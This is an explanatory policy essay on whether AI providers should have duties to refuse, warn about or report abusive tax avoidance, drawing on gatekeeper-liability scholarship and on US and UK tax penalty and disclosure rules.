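# Should AI Providers Have Gatekeeper Duties Like Those of Tax Advisers and Auditors?

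## Tax avoidance, gatekeepers and AI providers

A gatekeeper is a third party who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate. Tax advisers, auditors and lawyers are the standard examples. A company with a doubtful tax scheme usually needs an adviser to design it and, if the company is large, an auditor to approve the accounts that contain it. Lawmakers in many countries therefore punish advisers and auditors who let such schemes through. Taxpayers now also ask AI chatbots tax questions, but lawmakers have not imposed a comparable duty on the companies that build them.

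Suppose the owner of a profitable US business asks a chatbot for a way to create a tax loss that offsets this year's profit without the business losing any money. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes a scheme that would fit the request. A foreign person paid $100 for an asset that is now worth $20. The $80 loss is no use to someone who owes no US tax, so the foreigner puts the asset into a trust, which takes over the original $100 as the asset's "basis", the figure from which US law measures a gain or loss. Later the business owner receives the sole power to claim the contents of a smaller trust. If all five steps of the scheme work, the owner reports the $80 loss, while the foreigner still has property rights worth $20.

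A chatbot could plausibly devise a tax avoidance scheme. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, the legal texts, facts and goals behind 36 known schemes and asked it to find a way to achieve each goal. A tax-law expert gave 11 of the 36 answers full marks, and one answer appeared to be a previously unrecorded scheme. Much stronger models have since replaced o1-preview.

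An accountant who got the owner's request would have to consider the profession's ethics rules and the penalties US law imposes on preparers who put badly supported positions on a return. Congress and the professional bodies wrote these rules with human practitioners and their firms in mind.

### Planning, avoidance and evasion

Ordinary tax planning means using a relief for the purpose lawmakers intended. For example, the business owner pays into a retirement plan and takes the deduction Congress created to encourage such contributions. Tax evasion is illegal non-payment by concealment or false statement, as when the owner takes $10,000 in cash from customers and leaves it off the return. Abusive avoidance uses the letter of tax law to get a result that lawmakers did not intend and that courts or authorities would probably reject. The $80 loss is a fair example. Every step really happens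 and the return need not contain a false statement, but the owner deducts a loss that someone else suffered.

HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025), an estimate of unpaid tax by Britain's tax authority, defines avoidance similarly, as seeking an advantage "that Parliament never intended", often through artificial transactions with little or no purpose besides saving tax. It counts evasion and "legal interpretation" separately, the latter because a taxpayer can disagree with HMRC about what a rule means without using an artificial arrangement.

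Whether someone has evaded tax is mostly a question of fact, such as whether a taxpayer left cash off a return. Deciding whether an arrangement is abusive requires predicting how a court would read the law, and the person asking for help needs an answer long before any court gives one. Blair-Stanek and colleagues call an analysis "viable" if it has enough legal support that the taxpayer may escape penalties, and "correct" if it would hold up in court. They write that many schemes are viable without being correct, and that the people who use them are hoping the tax authority never checks.

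US courts can also reject a scheme that satisfies every word of the statute. Under the economic substance doctrine, which Congress added to the tax code in 2010, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from the tax bill, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Of the 36 schemes that Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected, 21 depended on what they call legal cleverness, the ingenious use of a text to avoid tax altogether, while ten put tax off to later years and five moved income between taxpayers. They took 29 of the 36 from the public list of "listed transactions", schemes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has named as abusive.

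### The ladder of legal support

Because many tax positions are arguable, US tax law grades them by strength instead of sorting them into right and wrong. The regulations define only one grade numerically, "more likely than not", which means a better than 50% chance of winning in litigation. *Substantial authority*, an older regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, places the standard of that name below "more likely than not" and above "reasonable basis".

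The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes reasonable basis as a standard "significantly higher than not frivolous". A position that is "merely arguable" does not meet it. The position must rest reasonably on one or more recognised legal authorities. The tax law firm Wood LLP gives rough odds for each grade in *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before*. These odds are a practitioner's rules of thumb, and another lawyer might give different ones.

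| Grade of support | Rough chance of winning | When it is enough for a paid preparer |
|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10–20% | Never |
| Reasonable basis | 20–25% | If the return discloses the position |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | For ordinary positions, without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | For tax shelters and reportable transactions |

The right-hand column follows the account of the preparer rules in The Tax Adviser, a journal for US practitioners. A tax shelter here means a plan with tax avoidance as a significant purpose, and a reportable transaction is one of a type that its users must disclose to the IRS. For both, disclosure does not lower the standard the preparer must meet.

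If a position on an ordinary business deduction has a one-in-four chance of being upheld, the preparer can put it on the return and disclose it. With the same odds, claiming the $80 loss, which looks very much like a tax shelter, leaves the preparer open to a penalty even if the return discloses it.

Taxpayers face graded standards too. The IRS can add a 20% penalty to a substantial underpayment. FBT Gibbons's *Avoiding IRS accuracy penalties for a substantial underpayment of tax* gives the two main defences as substantial authority, or a reasonable basis plus adequate disclosure. Reasonable cause is a separate defence. So a taxpayer with an ordinary position that meets one of these defences can lose the dispute and owe the tax but no penalty.

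Wood LLP notes that a lawyer who writes a formal opinion on a tax scheme must assume it will be audited, even though the real likelihood of an audit is low. Someone asking a chatbot about a scheme doesn't have to make that assumption, and may well want to know the odds of getting caught.

Tax law's confidence standards matter for AI because any duty to refuse needs a threshold. If a chatbot had to refuse only positions without a reasonable basis, it could still help with many schemes that would lose in court. Requiring every position to be more likely than not to succeed would prevent it from helping with positions that a human preparer may lawfully put on a return today.

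### What gatekeepers do

A tax adviser works for the client. The adviser explains the rules, suggests ways to pay less, often prepares the return and may argue the client's case if the tax authority objects. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present a fair picture. The company pays the auditor, but the opinion is for outsiders such as shareholders and lenders, who cannot inspect the books themselves. An adviser would consider whether the owner can claim the $80 loss, while an auditor would check whether the business has set aside enough money to pay the tax if the claim fails.

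Lawmakers can ask either of them to do four different things about a client's misconduct. The mildest is to check the facts. Before relying on the $80 loss, an adviser could ask for proof that the foreign owner exists, that the asset really cost $100 and that it is worth only $20. Some schemes depend entirely on such a number. Blair-Stanek and colleagues left these schemes out of their collection because uncertain valuations involve arithmetic, not legal language. A chatbot that sees only the figures a user types in would have trouble with these schemes for the same reason.

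A gatekeeper may also have to warn the client that a court would probably reject the loss and that a penalty could follow. The client then decides whether to go ahead. A duty to refuse goes further and bars the gatekeeper from designing the structure, preparing the return or signing the audit opinion. Refusal stops the scheme only if the client cannot easily get the same help elsewhere.

Under a duty to report, the gatekeeper tells an authority about suspected misconduct, sometimes without the client's knowledge. This can work even when refusal would not, because the authority learns of the scheme wherever the client goes next. But reporting fits poorly with the adviser's role, because clients speak to advisers in confidence and may say less, or stop asking for advice, if the adviser might pass it on. It is easier to reconcile with the auditor's role, since outsiders already rely on auditors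 to be candid.

A duty to report would also demand more of a chatbot's maker than a duty to warn, which takes only a few sentences in the answer. Before reporting a user, someone would have to decide that the conversation showed real misconduct and not curiosity, a student's homework or a tax inspector's research, and then work out who the user was.

### Providers, deployers and the people who use them

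An AI provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it to the public or to other businesses. Examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A deployer is a business that builds a service on a provider's model, such as a tax program that answers customers' questions as they fill in a return. The deployer of a tax program knows that its customers want help with tax, and it may hold their income records. The provider of a general chatbot gets tax questions mixed in with requests for recipes and computer code, and usually knows only what the user has typed.

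Tax authorities have so far addressed deployers and advisers. In January 2026 HMRC told software developers that products using generative AI should "clearly flag" complex areas and indicate when a customer may need professional advice, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on AI Use in Tax Software* (2026). This is an early form of a duty to warn, though only as good-practice guidance. It covers commercial products that help people submit returns or other information to HMRC, as ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, explained in *HMRC sets expectations for AI in tax software* (2026). A general chatbot that sketches a trust structure and files nothing is not obviously covered. In the United States, preliminary IRS guidelines call on tax firms to exercise due diligence on what AI produces, according to Gaetano's *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros*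 (2026). This leaves responsibility with the human adviser and does not help taxpayers who have no adviser.

Many taxpayers use AI for tax help. Cutajar's *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes* (2026) describes freelancers who ask ChatGPT what they can deduct and small landlords who have Claude work out the tax on their rental income, partly because an accountant seems an unnecessary expense. The best recent figure comes from the *Survey of U.S. Taxpayers Who Have Filed* (2026) by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. It surveyed 1,200 filers on 23 and 24 March and found that 19% had used AI to help prepare their return, including 30% of those under 45 and 6% of those aged 55 and over. The most common use was asking about tax rules and deductions, at 20% of all filers, though that figure also counts people who only planned to use AI.

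Other surveys have similar results. MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist* reports on one in which the most common uses of AI were identifying deductions or credits (26%), reviewing returns for errors (25%) and answering tax questions (25%). In Britain, one in five sole traders use AI for tax and accounting support, according to a Starling Bank survey that Flanagan cites in *4 ways AI can help with your tax return*.

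Most people who ask chatbots about tax are not asking about anything abusive. Government Technology (2026) reported that OpenAI counted four times as many tax-related searches on ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. A third concerned earnings and withholding, another 30% were requests for help with forms and tax software, and only a tenth concerned investments and retirement reporting. A duty that covered every tax conversation would therefore mainly affect people trying to fill in a form correctly.

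Some evidence suggests that chatbots can also take the place of human help. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* reports a field experiment in which researchers gave 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, a website with instructions and evidence for a property tax appeal, and gave a random half of them a chatbot as well. Of the households with the chatbot, 78% started a conversation, and access to it raised the probability that a household would appeal without human help. Appealing a property valuation is lawful, but if people considering artificial losses behave the same way, they will not consult an adviser who might have refused to help them.

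### The question

The central question is whether the law should require an AI provider to refuse to help with abusive tax avoidance, to report such requests to the tax authority, or to do neither. Fact-checking and warnings matter mostly as milder alternatives. If a clear warning would do nearly as much good as a refusal, the case for requiring refusal is weaker. Deployers often know more about the taxpayer than the provider does, so a duty that makes little sense for the maker of a general chatbot might suit the maker of a tax program.

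No such duty should apply to ordinary tax planning, but a badly drafted rule could cover it anyway. Evasion is an easier case because there is little doubt that the law forbids helping someone hide income or invent an expense. Cases like the $80 loss are harder because the provider would have to act on a guess about what a court might decide years later.

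## When the law should hold a third party responsible

The owner who deducts the foreigner's $80 loss already risks a 20% penalty. Punishing the adviser as well needs its own justification, since it makes one person answer for another's choice and probably raises the price of advice for everybody. Most discussion of when that is worth doing starts with *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. He considered people who neither commit the misconduct nor gain most from it but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud or employers who could decline to hire workers without legal status. He used "gatekeeper liability" for cases where such people can block the misconduct by refusing to help.

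*Beyond Liability* (Cunningham, 2007) explains that a gatekeeper who cannot persuade a client to correct a false statement resigns or declines to sign, but keeps the client's secret. A whistleblower tells the authorities or the public. Kraakman's theory therefore applies mostly to a duty to refuse cooperation, and a duty to report needs some further argument.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman argued that gatekeeper liability is likely to succeed only if four things are true at once:

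- Workable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter the misconduct.
- Gatekeepers lack strong enough private reasons to block it.
- Gatekeepers can and will block it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Penalties on wrongdoers often fail because the authorities catch too few of them. Suppose a client saves $1 million in tax with an abusive scheme and has a 10% chance of having to repay it with a 20% penalty. The expected cost is 10% of $1.2 million, or $120,000. Ignoring interest, the penalty would have to exceed $9 million to make the scheme unprofitable. Few legislatures would set a penalty of nine times the tax, and many taxpayers couldn't pay it. If the authority caught 90% of such schemes, the expected cost would be $1.08 million, so the existing 20% penalty would be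 enough and the law wouldn't need to involve the adviser.

Some gatekeepers may already have private reasons to prevent misconduct. If advisers turn away abusive clients because one scandal would lose them all their other business, liability adds little besides legal expense.

In tax, the hardest condition to meet is often that the third party can reliably block misconduct. A US public company must have an auditor certify its annual report, though it can look for a lenient one, but nobody has to hire a tax adviser. If nine in ten advisers refuse to set up the trust for the $80 loss, the owner only has to find the tenth or, now, ask a chatbot.

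Detection can also cost more than it is worth. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers*, cites the case of Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly fooled the company's auditors by disabling accounting software and keeping a second set of books. Any gatekeeper would have had to spend a great deal to uncover that, and Partnoy thinks both the search and the later litigation over whether the auditors should have found it would have negligible value to society. In tax, an adviser who designs a scheme already knows its purpose, but a preparer who receives a finished loss figure in April, with a plausible explanation, may have to investigate extensively to discover it.

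### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman also divided gatekeepers into what he called bouncers and chaperones. A bouncer keeps wrongdoers out at the point of entry. For example, a bartender may ask a young customer for proof of age, a check that takes seconds and establishes a single fact. A chaperone has a continuing relationship with the client and can notice trouble as it develops. An underwriter, the bank that sells a company's new shares to investors, may spend months with the company's managers and can insist on changes before the sale goes ahead.

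Bouncers are cheap, but they can enforce only rules they can check quickly. Their mistakes harm strangers, who may never find out why they were turned away. Chaperones learn more and can correct a client without dropping it. But they get to know the client, who usually pays them, so over time they have more reason to go along with its misconduct.

Tax work includes both bouncers and chaperones. A shopfront preparer who sees a customer for half an hour a year is close to a bouncer, while an adviser who restructures a family business over several months is a chaperone. A lawmaker who wants advisers to recognise abusive avoidance is mostly asking them to be chaperones, because such avoidance depends on purpose and on how the steps fit together.

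### Why gatekeepers fail

For years many scholars thought that reputation would keep gatekeepers honest with little help from the law. *Gatekeeper Failures* (Fox, 2008), a review of a book by the Columbia law professor John Coffee, sets out the reasoning. Coffee calls gatekeepers "reputational intermediaries". A company that sells shares knows far more about its prospects than investors do, and investors have reason to doubt what it tells them. An auditor that has spent decades approving only accounts it reasonably believes to be accurate can lend the company some of its own credibility. If the accounts prove false, the auditor loses some of that credibility with every other client.

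Enron, an American energy company with misleading accounts, collapsed at the end of 2001. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* called it a paradigm of "gatekeeper failure". That October, 16 of the 17 brokers' analysts who covered Enron still rated it a buy or strong buy, according to a report in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, on a talk Coffee gave.

One of Coffee's explanations in the talk was that auditors' potential liability had fallen while the gains from aggressive accounting had grown. He pointed to restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. These averaged 49 a year from 1990 to 1997 and reached 156 in 2000. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits others, such as a booming stock market that rewarded managers for inflated profits.

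Fox highlights another of Coffee's points, about who employs the gatekeeper. Auditors are supposed to serve shareholders, but shareholders are too scattered to supervise them, so managers do the hiring and firing. Coffee compares such gatekeepers to watchdogs that have become the pets of the people who feed them. Neither writer thinks tougher rules for the existing gatekeepers would be enough. Coffee would require an outside lawyer to certify a company's regular filings. Fox would give that job to an investment bank, which would face limited liability if it failed to investigate properly.

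Another argument applies even when supervision is strong. *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) treats reputation as one of a firm's assets, which the firm may sensibly use up when it gains more than it loses by doing so. Suppose an auditor's approval lets a company sell shares for $50 that are really worth $25. The company gains $25 a share and can pass some of that to the auditor through higher fees or future work. Investors will trust the auditor less once they find out, but that loss comes later and may be smaller than the auditor's gain.

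The client may not want a strict gatekeeper. Shapira and Eckstein (2024) argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that executives use shareholders' money to buy "plausible deniability" from the outside firms that companies hire to design compliance programmes and investigate misconduct. They add that these firms have a growing line of business to protect. Lawsuits seldom correct this, because a plaintiff usually has to show bad faith, and the documents that might prove it belong to the executives.

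Reputation may constrain tax advisers even less than it constrains auditors. Clients value an auditor's good reputation because investors care about it. A tax adviser's opinion usually has no outside audience except the tax authority, and some clients will pay more for an adviser known for finding savings that others refuse to pursue.

### How large the penalty has to be

If reputation is not enough, the law can add a penalty, but a small one may have little effect. Suppose an adviser charges $100,000 to set up an abusive scheme, the authorities have a 10% chance of detecting the adviser's part in it, and the penalty is half the fee. The expected penalty is then 10% of $50,000, or $5,000. An adviser who cares only about money takes the work and expects to be $95,000 better off.

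With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $1 million to deter this adviser from earning the $100,000 fee. In general, the penalty must be larger than the gain divided by the chance of detection. The threshold would be $2 million with a 5% chance and $400,000 with a 25% chance.

Other costs reduce the penalty needed to deter the adviser. If the work costs the adviser $40,000, the gain is only $60,000, and a penalty above $600,000 is enough. The risk to the adviser's reputation can also reduce the penalty needed. If exposure would cost the adviser $700,000 in future profits, the original threshold of $1 million falls to $300,000.

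This arithmetic also provides the best argument for penalizing advisers. Deterring the client who saves $1 million took a penalty of more than $9 million, while deterring the adviser who earns $100,000 from the same scheme takes a little over $1 million, because the adviser has less to gain. However, the client can share the savings. A client who stands to save $1 million might offer a fee of $500,000, and a fixed penalty of $1.1 million would then no longer deter the adviser. Setting the penalty as a multiple of the fee addresses this, because the penalty then rises with the offer.

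### Liability without fault

Lawmakers must also decide whether a careful gatekeeper should pay for harm caused by a client's misconduct. Under a fault-based rule, a gatekeeper is liable only if it knew of the misconduct or failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it must pay however careful it was.

The usual argument for strict liability is that it spares courts a long and expensive inquiry into whether the gatekeeper did enough, and leaves the gatekeeper to decide which checks are worth their cost. Partnoy adds that the "due diligence" defence, which requires proof of a reasonable investigation, encourages work that will look good in court. He complains of law firms that spend untold hours on due diligence and then give extraordinarily narrow opinions.

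Partnoy doesn't want unlimited strict liability, which he thinks would be draconian and would make gatekeeping unprofitable. He and Coffee each proposed a limited form for securities fraud. Under Partnoy's plan, a gatekeeper would agree in advance to pay a published percentage of any damages the company pays, perhaps 10%, with a minimum set by law. Coffee would cap liability at a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual revenue the gatekeeper had recently earned from the client, and he would exclude lawyers.

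Partnoy objects that Coffee's formula ignores the size of the fraud. A gatekeeper would owe the same for $100 of harm as for $100 million, and so would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. Coffee worries that having to pay a percentage of an enormous loss could bankrupt an audit firm, when only four big ones were left. He also doubts that those four would compete to accept more liability, or that managers would want them to. Partnoy partly concedes the last point. He wants a legal minimum because managers might in effect bribe a gatekeeper with high fees now and low liability later.

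On Partnoy's figures, the two plans differ mainly in how they divide liability among gatekeepers, not in the total amount. Partnoy cites an average audit fee of $1.3 million, which would make Coffee's limit $13 million if it counted audit fees alone. He also cites average settlements in securities class actions of roughly $15 million to $25 million in 2000–2002.

Neither writer had tax advice in mind, but their formulas can be applied to the adviser with the $100,000 fee. If the scheme costs the public $1 million, Coffee's limit is $1 million and Partnoy's 10% share is $100,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the adviser's expected cost is $100,000 under Coffee's formula, which equals the fee, and $10,000 under Partnoy's, which leaves the scheme very profitable. If the scheme costs the public $20 million, Partnoy's share rises to $2 million and its expected cost to $200,000, but Coffee's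 limit stays at $1 million. So a percentage of the harm works badly when the adviser keeps a large part of the savings, and a multiple of the fee works badly when inexpensive advice does a lot of damage.

### What strict liability does to honest clients

Gatekeepers can pass expected liability on to their clients, and if they cannot tell good clients from bad ones, they have to charge everyone for it. Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that the higher price may drive out only law-abiding clients instead of screening out wrongdoers.

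Suppose an adviser has 100 clients, and two of them will use the advice abusively, each saving $500,000 in tax and causing the public an equal loss. The adviser does not know which two. If strict liability makes the adviser pay for all of the harm, the expected bill is $1 million, or $10,000 per client.

An honest client whose advice is worth $8,000 now leaves. The two abusive clients stay, since a $10,000 charge is small compared with a saving of $500,000. The adviser must then spread the same $1 million over fewer people, which drives away other honest clients.

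| Honest clients left | Abusive clients left | Extra charge per client |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 48 | 2 | $20,000 |
| 18 | 2 | $50,000 |
| 8 | 2 | $100,000 |
| 0 | 2 | $500,000 |

The charge uses up the abusive clients' entire saving only in the last row, when the adviser has no honest clients left. In a real market, the number of honest clients who leave would depend on how much they value the advice. If most of them would pay $30,000 extra, few would leave. The example also assumes that every abusive scheme is detected. With a 10% chance of detection, the first charge would be only $1,000, so fewer honest clients would leave, but the adviser would also have much less reason to worry about the other two.

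Hamdani also argues that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients and stop misconduct. If a $1,000 check always identifies the abusive clients, the adviser spends $100,000 on checks, avoids a $1 million bill by turning the two away, and charges the remaining 98 a little over $1,000 each. If the check catches only one of the two, the adviser spends $100,000 on checks and still owes $500,000, or about $6,060 for each of the 99 remaining clients. Whether strict liability protects the public or mainly punishes honest clients depends largely on how well the gatekeeper can tell honest clients from abusive ones.

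Under a fault-based rule, an adviser who made the reasonable $1,000 check would owe nothing for the abusive client it missed. Each of the 99 clients would pay about $1,010 extra, and most would stay, but the public would bear the remaining $500,000. A court would also have to decide, perhaps years later, whether the check had been good enough.

Charging riskier clients more could ease the problem. Partnoy notes that gatekeepers who cannot uncover a client's private information base their fee on average expected liability, but that they can often spot warning signs and adjust the fee. Under Coffee's plan, however, a higher fee would also raise the limit on the gatekeeper's liability, which defeats part of the purpose.

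Liability can also discourage useful work. Cunningham observes that auditors have long resisted committing to look for fraud in an ordinary audit, and he thinks this is partly because they fear that showing they can do a task will make them liable for failing at it. He suggests adding rewards for gatekeepers who perform well, whereas existing law offers them only lighter punishment.

### Reporting suspicions to a regulator

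Most financial laws punish a gatekeeper that knew of a client's misconduct or was negligent in missing it. In *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, a summary of an article he wrote with Colby Mangels, Gadinis argues that this perversely leads firms to take great care not to find out, because a banker who half suspects a client is safer not asking the next question.

Gadinis and Mangels propose that gatekeepers report mere suspicions to regulators, such as when a client's reasons for a transaction have gaps or the information is inconsistent. Reports would be anonymous, so a legitimate transaction could go ahead without damaging the gatekeeper's relationship with the client. They expect two benefits. First, suspicions arise early, sometimes before the gatekeeper has done any work for the client, when the gatekeeper has less loyalty to the client and less money at stake. Second, a regulator can combine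 reports from several gatekeepers who have each seen only part of the client's dealings.

Partnoy describes, for another purpose, how the accounting firm Ernst & Young received warnings about a scheme to overstate profits at its client HealthSouth nearly a year before the scheme came to light, but its partners could not confirm them. A duty to report suspicions would probably apply in such a case, even though a duty that depends on knowledge might not.

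The model is anti-money-laundering law, which Gadinis and Mangels trace to Switzerland in the 1970s. Banks and some other firms must file confidential reports of suspected laundering, called suspicious activity reports. Gadinis says that the US Treasury receives more than 1.5 million of them a year and that investigators have also used them against tax evasion. The penalties for missing something can be severe. J.P. Morgan paid $2.6 billion for failing to spot Bernard Madoff's fraud, and hired 8,000 compliance staff in 2014 alone. The volume of reports shows that firms comply, but a firm afraid of a large fine may report too much, and regulators can't read everything closely.

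Andrew Tuch, another legal scholar, supports Gadinis and Mangels's proposal but sees a problem with the immunity it offers. The proposal would keep existing gatekeeper liability and give immunity to anyone who reports and continues to act in good faith. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) considers an underwriter that suspects fraud in a share offering and reports it. If courts read the immunity narrowly, the underwriter must still investigate as thoroughly as before, and it may be worse off because its report shows that it had seen warning signs. If courts read the immunity broadly, the report protects the underwriter from liability under the ordinary securities laws, and it has much less reason to keep investigating.

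A tax adviser who reported the $80 loss and then prepared the return anyway would face the same dilemma. A broad immunity would let the adviser collect the fee safely, while under a narrow one the report might become evidence against the adviser.

Tuch also has a more general doubt. Gatekeeper liability supplements the liability of the individuals and companies that commit the wrong, so its supporters have to show that the combination deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives. He thinks this depends on many complex conditions that are hard to establish. That is a fair warning about Kraakman's list, since every item on it is a factual claim about a particular market. Tuch would extend the proposal so that gatekeepers on the same deal share information, because it may take two of them to notice a problem.

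### Large firms as enforcers

Accountants and lawyers are small compared with many of their clients, and a client can replace them. US regulators have increasingly turned to much more powerful companies to police other businesses. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how agencies have required BP to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms, American Express to monitor independent debt collectors, and Facebook to check app developers' privacy safeguards.

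Large platforms differ from auditors because the businesses they police depend on them. A regulator's earlier order required Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices, but if the auditor refused, Facebook could hire another. An app developer policed by Facebook can't replace it so easily, because losing access to a very large company's customers can be devastating. These large firms therefore come closer than professional advisers to meeting Kraakman's requirement that wrongdoers have no easy way round the gatekeeper. Van Loo also mentions an older precedent in tax, where conscripting businesses was crucial to putting a personal income tax into effect.

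Online platforms have mostly escaped duties of this kind. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) reports that courts and legislatures feared liability would hold back innovation, growth and access for users, and assumed that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors voluntarily. Scholars once made the same assumption about auditors, trusting that concern for their reputations was a strong enough incentive.

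Van Loo considers the use of large companies as enforcers too new and too little studied for firm conclusions, and he does not endorse it. His main worry is accountability. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before adopting a rule. When it orders a company to police others, the company makes its decisions without that process, and courts are unlikely to overturn them. But a regulator already supervises these companies and may find it easier to watch a few of them than thousands of small advisers.

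Landlords, phone companies, credit card companies and internet platforms all make money from customers who sometimes break the law. The law professor Eugene Volokh raises the related concern that making such businesses responsible for their customers' conduct could give them more power over those customers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Reverse Spider-Man Principle* has the subtitle "With Great Responsibility Comes Great Power". If a phone company were liable for what its customers said on calls, it would have a reason to listen in. A tax adviser under a similar duty learns more about clients who have chosen that adviser and can choose another, but a company with many millions of customers would be watching a large part of the public.

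## Penalties and disclosure rules for tax advisers

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain treat tax advisers as gatekeepers through penalties and disclosure rules. Penalties apply to an adviser when a scheme fails, often years after the sale. Disclosure rules require the adviser to tell the tax authority about a scheme while it is still on the market, whether or not it works. Britain added several new powers in 2026.

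### American penalties

Section 6694 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Understatement of taxpayer's liability by tax return preparer*, sets the main penalty on paid preparers. A preparer owes it when a position without the required legal support causes a return to understate the tax, and the preparer knew or reasonably should have known of the position. The preparer need not have known that the position was weak. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half the preparer's income from that return. For a wilful attempt to understate tax, or a reckless disregard of the rules, it is the greater of $5,000 or 75% of that income. Reasonable cause and good faith are a defence to the lower penalty, and the IRS must refund either one if a final decision finds that the return did not understate the tax.

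Until 2007 these penalties were flat sums of $250 and $1,000. Congress then tied them to income and, as the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2009) explains, also required preparers to believe that an undisclosed position would more likely than not succeed. Clients still needed only substantial authority to avoid their own penalty, so a preparer could be fined for a position the client could take without penalty. In 2008 Congress adopted the graded standards that preparers face today and made them retroactive for ordinary positions.

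Section 6700 penalises promoters, meaning anyone who organises or sells a tax plan and makes a statement about its tax benefits that they know, or have reason to know, is false on a material point. The penalty is half the promoter's gross income from the activity. The section also penalises a promoter who values an asset at more than twice its correct value, even unknowingly, but that penalty is at most $1,000.

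Counsel Stack's *Penalties for aiding and abetting understatement of tax liability* reproduces Section 6701, which covers anyone who aids, assists or advises on any portion of a return or claim. But the IRS must show that the person actually knew the document would understate someone's tax. The penalty is small, at $1,000 for an individual client's tax and $10,000 for a corporation's, and the IRS can charge it only once per client for each tax period.

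Lawyers, accountants and other professionals who represent clients before the IRS must also follow Circular 230, a set of Treasury regulations. When giving written advice, they must make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts, rely only on reasonable factual assumptions, and ignore the low odds of an audit. Anyone advising on a return position must tell the client which penalties are reasonably likely to apply and whether disclosure would avoid them. The Treasury can censure, suspend or disbar violators and fine them up to the gross income they earned from the conduct. For most breaches, it must show wilfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence.

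### American disclosure rules

The disclosure rules apply to reportable transactions. These include listed transactions, schemes sold on condition of confidentiality for a large enough fee, schemes whose promoter promises a refund if the tax benefit fails, and very large losses. An individual's loss usually has to reach $2 million in a single year to be reportable.

Section 6111 applies to a "material advisor", someone who gives material help with a reportable transaction and earns more than a set amount from it. When the benefits go mainly to individuals, that amount is $50,000, or $10,000 for a listed transaction. The adviser must describe the scheme to the IRS by the end of the month after the quarter in which they became a material advisor. Section 6112 requires them to keep a list of clients and hand it over within 20 business days of a written request.

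Under section 6707, an adviser who does not file owes $50,000. For a listed transaction, the penalty is $200,000 or half the income from the advice, whichever is greater, and the share rises to 75% if the failure is intentional. Section 6708 charges $10,000 for each day that the client list is late, unless the adviser has reasonable cause.

Clients must also disclose, by attaching a form to their tax return. The duties depend heavily on whether the IRS has listed a scheme. Courts have set aside some listings because the IRS made them by informal notice, without first inviting public comment, and it has had to reissue several as regulations.

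### Disclosure in Britain

Britain relies more on general descriptions, which it calls hallmarks. Under HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes* (2022), its guidance on the DOTAS regime, a scheme must be disclosed if it might be expected to give someone a tax advantage, that advantage is one of its main benefits, and it fits a hallmark. Confidentiality from HMRC is one hallmark and an unusually high fee is another. A third covers schemes whose promoter expects several individuals to use substantially the same arrangement to generate losses. A scheme may have to be disclosed even if HMRC already knows about it.

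The promoter normally has to disclose within five days of a trigger such as making the scheme available to clients. HMRC then issues a scheme reference number, which the promoter passes to clients, who put it on their tax returns. The promoter also sends HMRC periodic lists of those clients. Disclosure does not change the tax result, but HMRC learns how the scheme works and can identify who has used it.

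The duty to disclose passes to the client if the promoter is abroad and does not disclose, or is a lawyer who cannot disclose without breaching legal privilege. People who devise a scheme for themselves must disclose it within 30 days of putting it into effect, if it still fits a hallmark. An "introducer", who only puts customers in touch with a promoter, has no automatic duty to disclose but must answer HMRC's questions.

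HMRC used to have to ask a tribunal to impose penalties for non-disclosure, which could reach £1 million. In *HMRC v PNO Group Limited* (National Archives, 2025), HMRC applied for a penalty in July 2022, but the tribunal did not decide the matter until December 2025, when the company was already in liquidation. Since 18 March 2026 HMRC has been able to impose the penalties itself, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026). The government also planned to make non-disclosure a crime but dropped the idea after professional bodies objected, according to *Agent Standards* in the British professional magazine *Tax Adviser*.

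### The enablers' penalty

The *Finance (No. 2) Act 2017* penalises everyone who "enabled" an abusive arrangement that HMRC later defeats. Enablers can be designers, managers, marketers, finance providers, or participants whose involvement the scheme needs. Each must pay a penalty equal to the full fee they received for their part, less any other penalty HMRC has already assessed for the same conduct.

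An arrangement with a tax advantage as one of its main purposes is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks the arrangement unreasonable must also ask whether anyone could reasonably disagree. If informed opinion is honestly divided, the arrangement is not abusive, even if HMRC wins the tax case.

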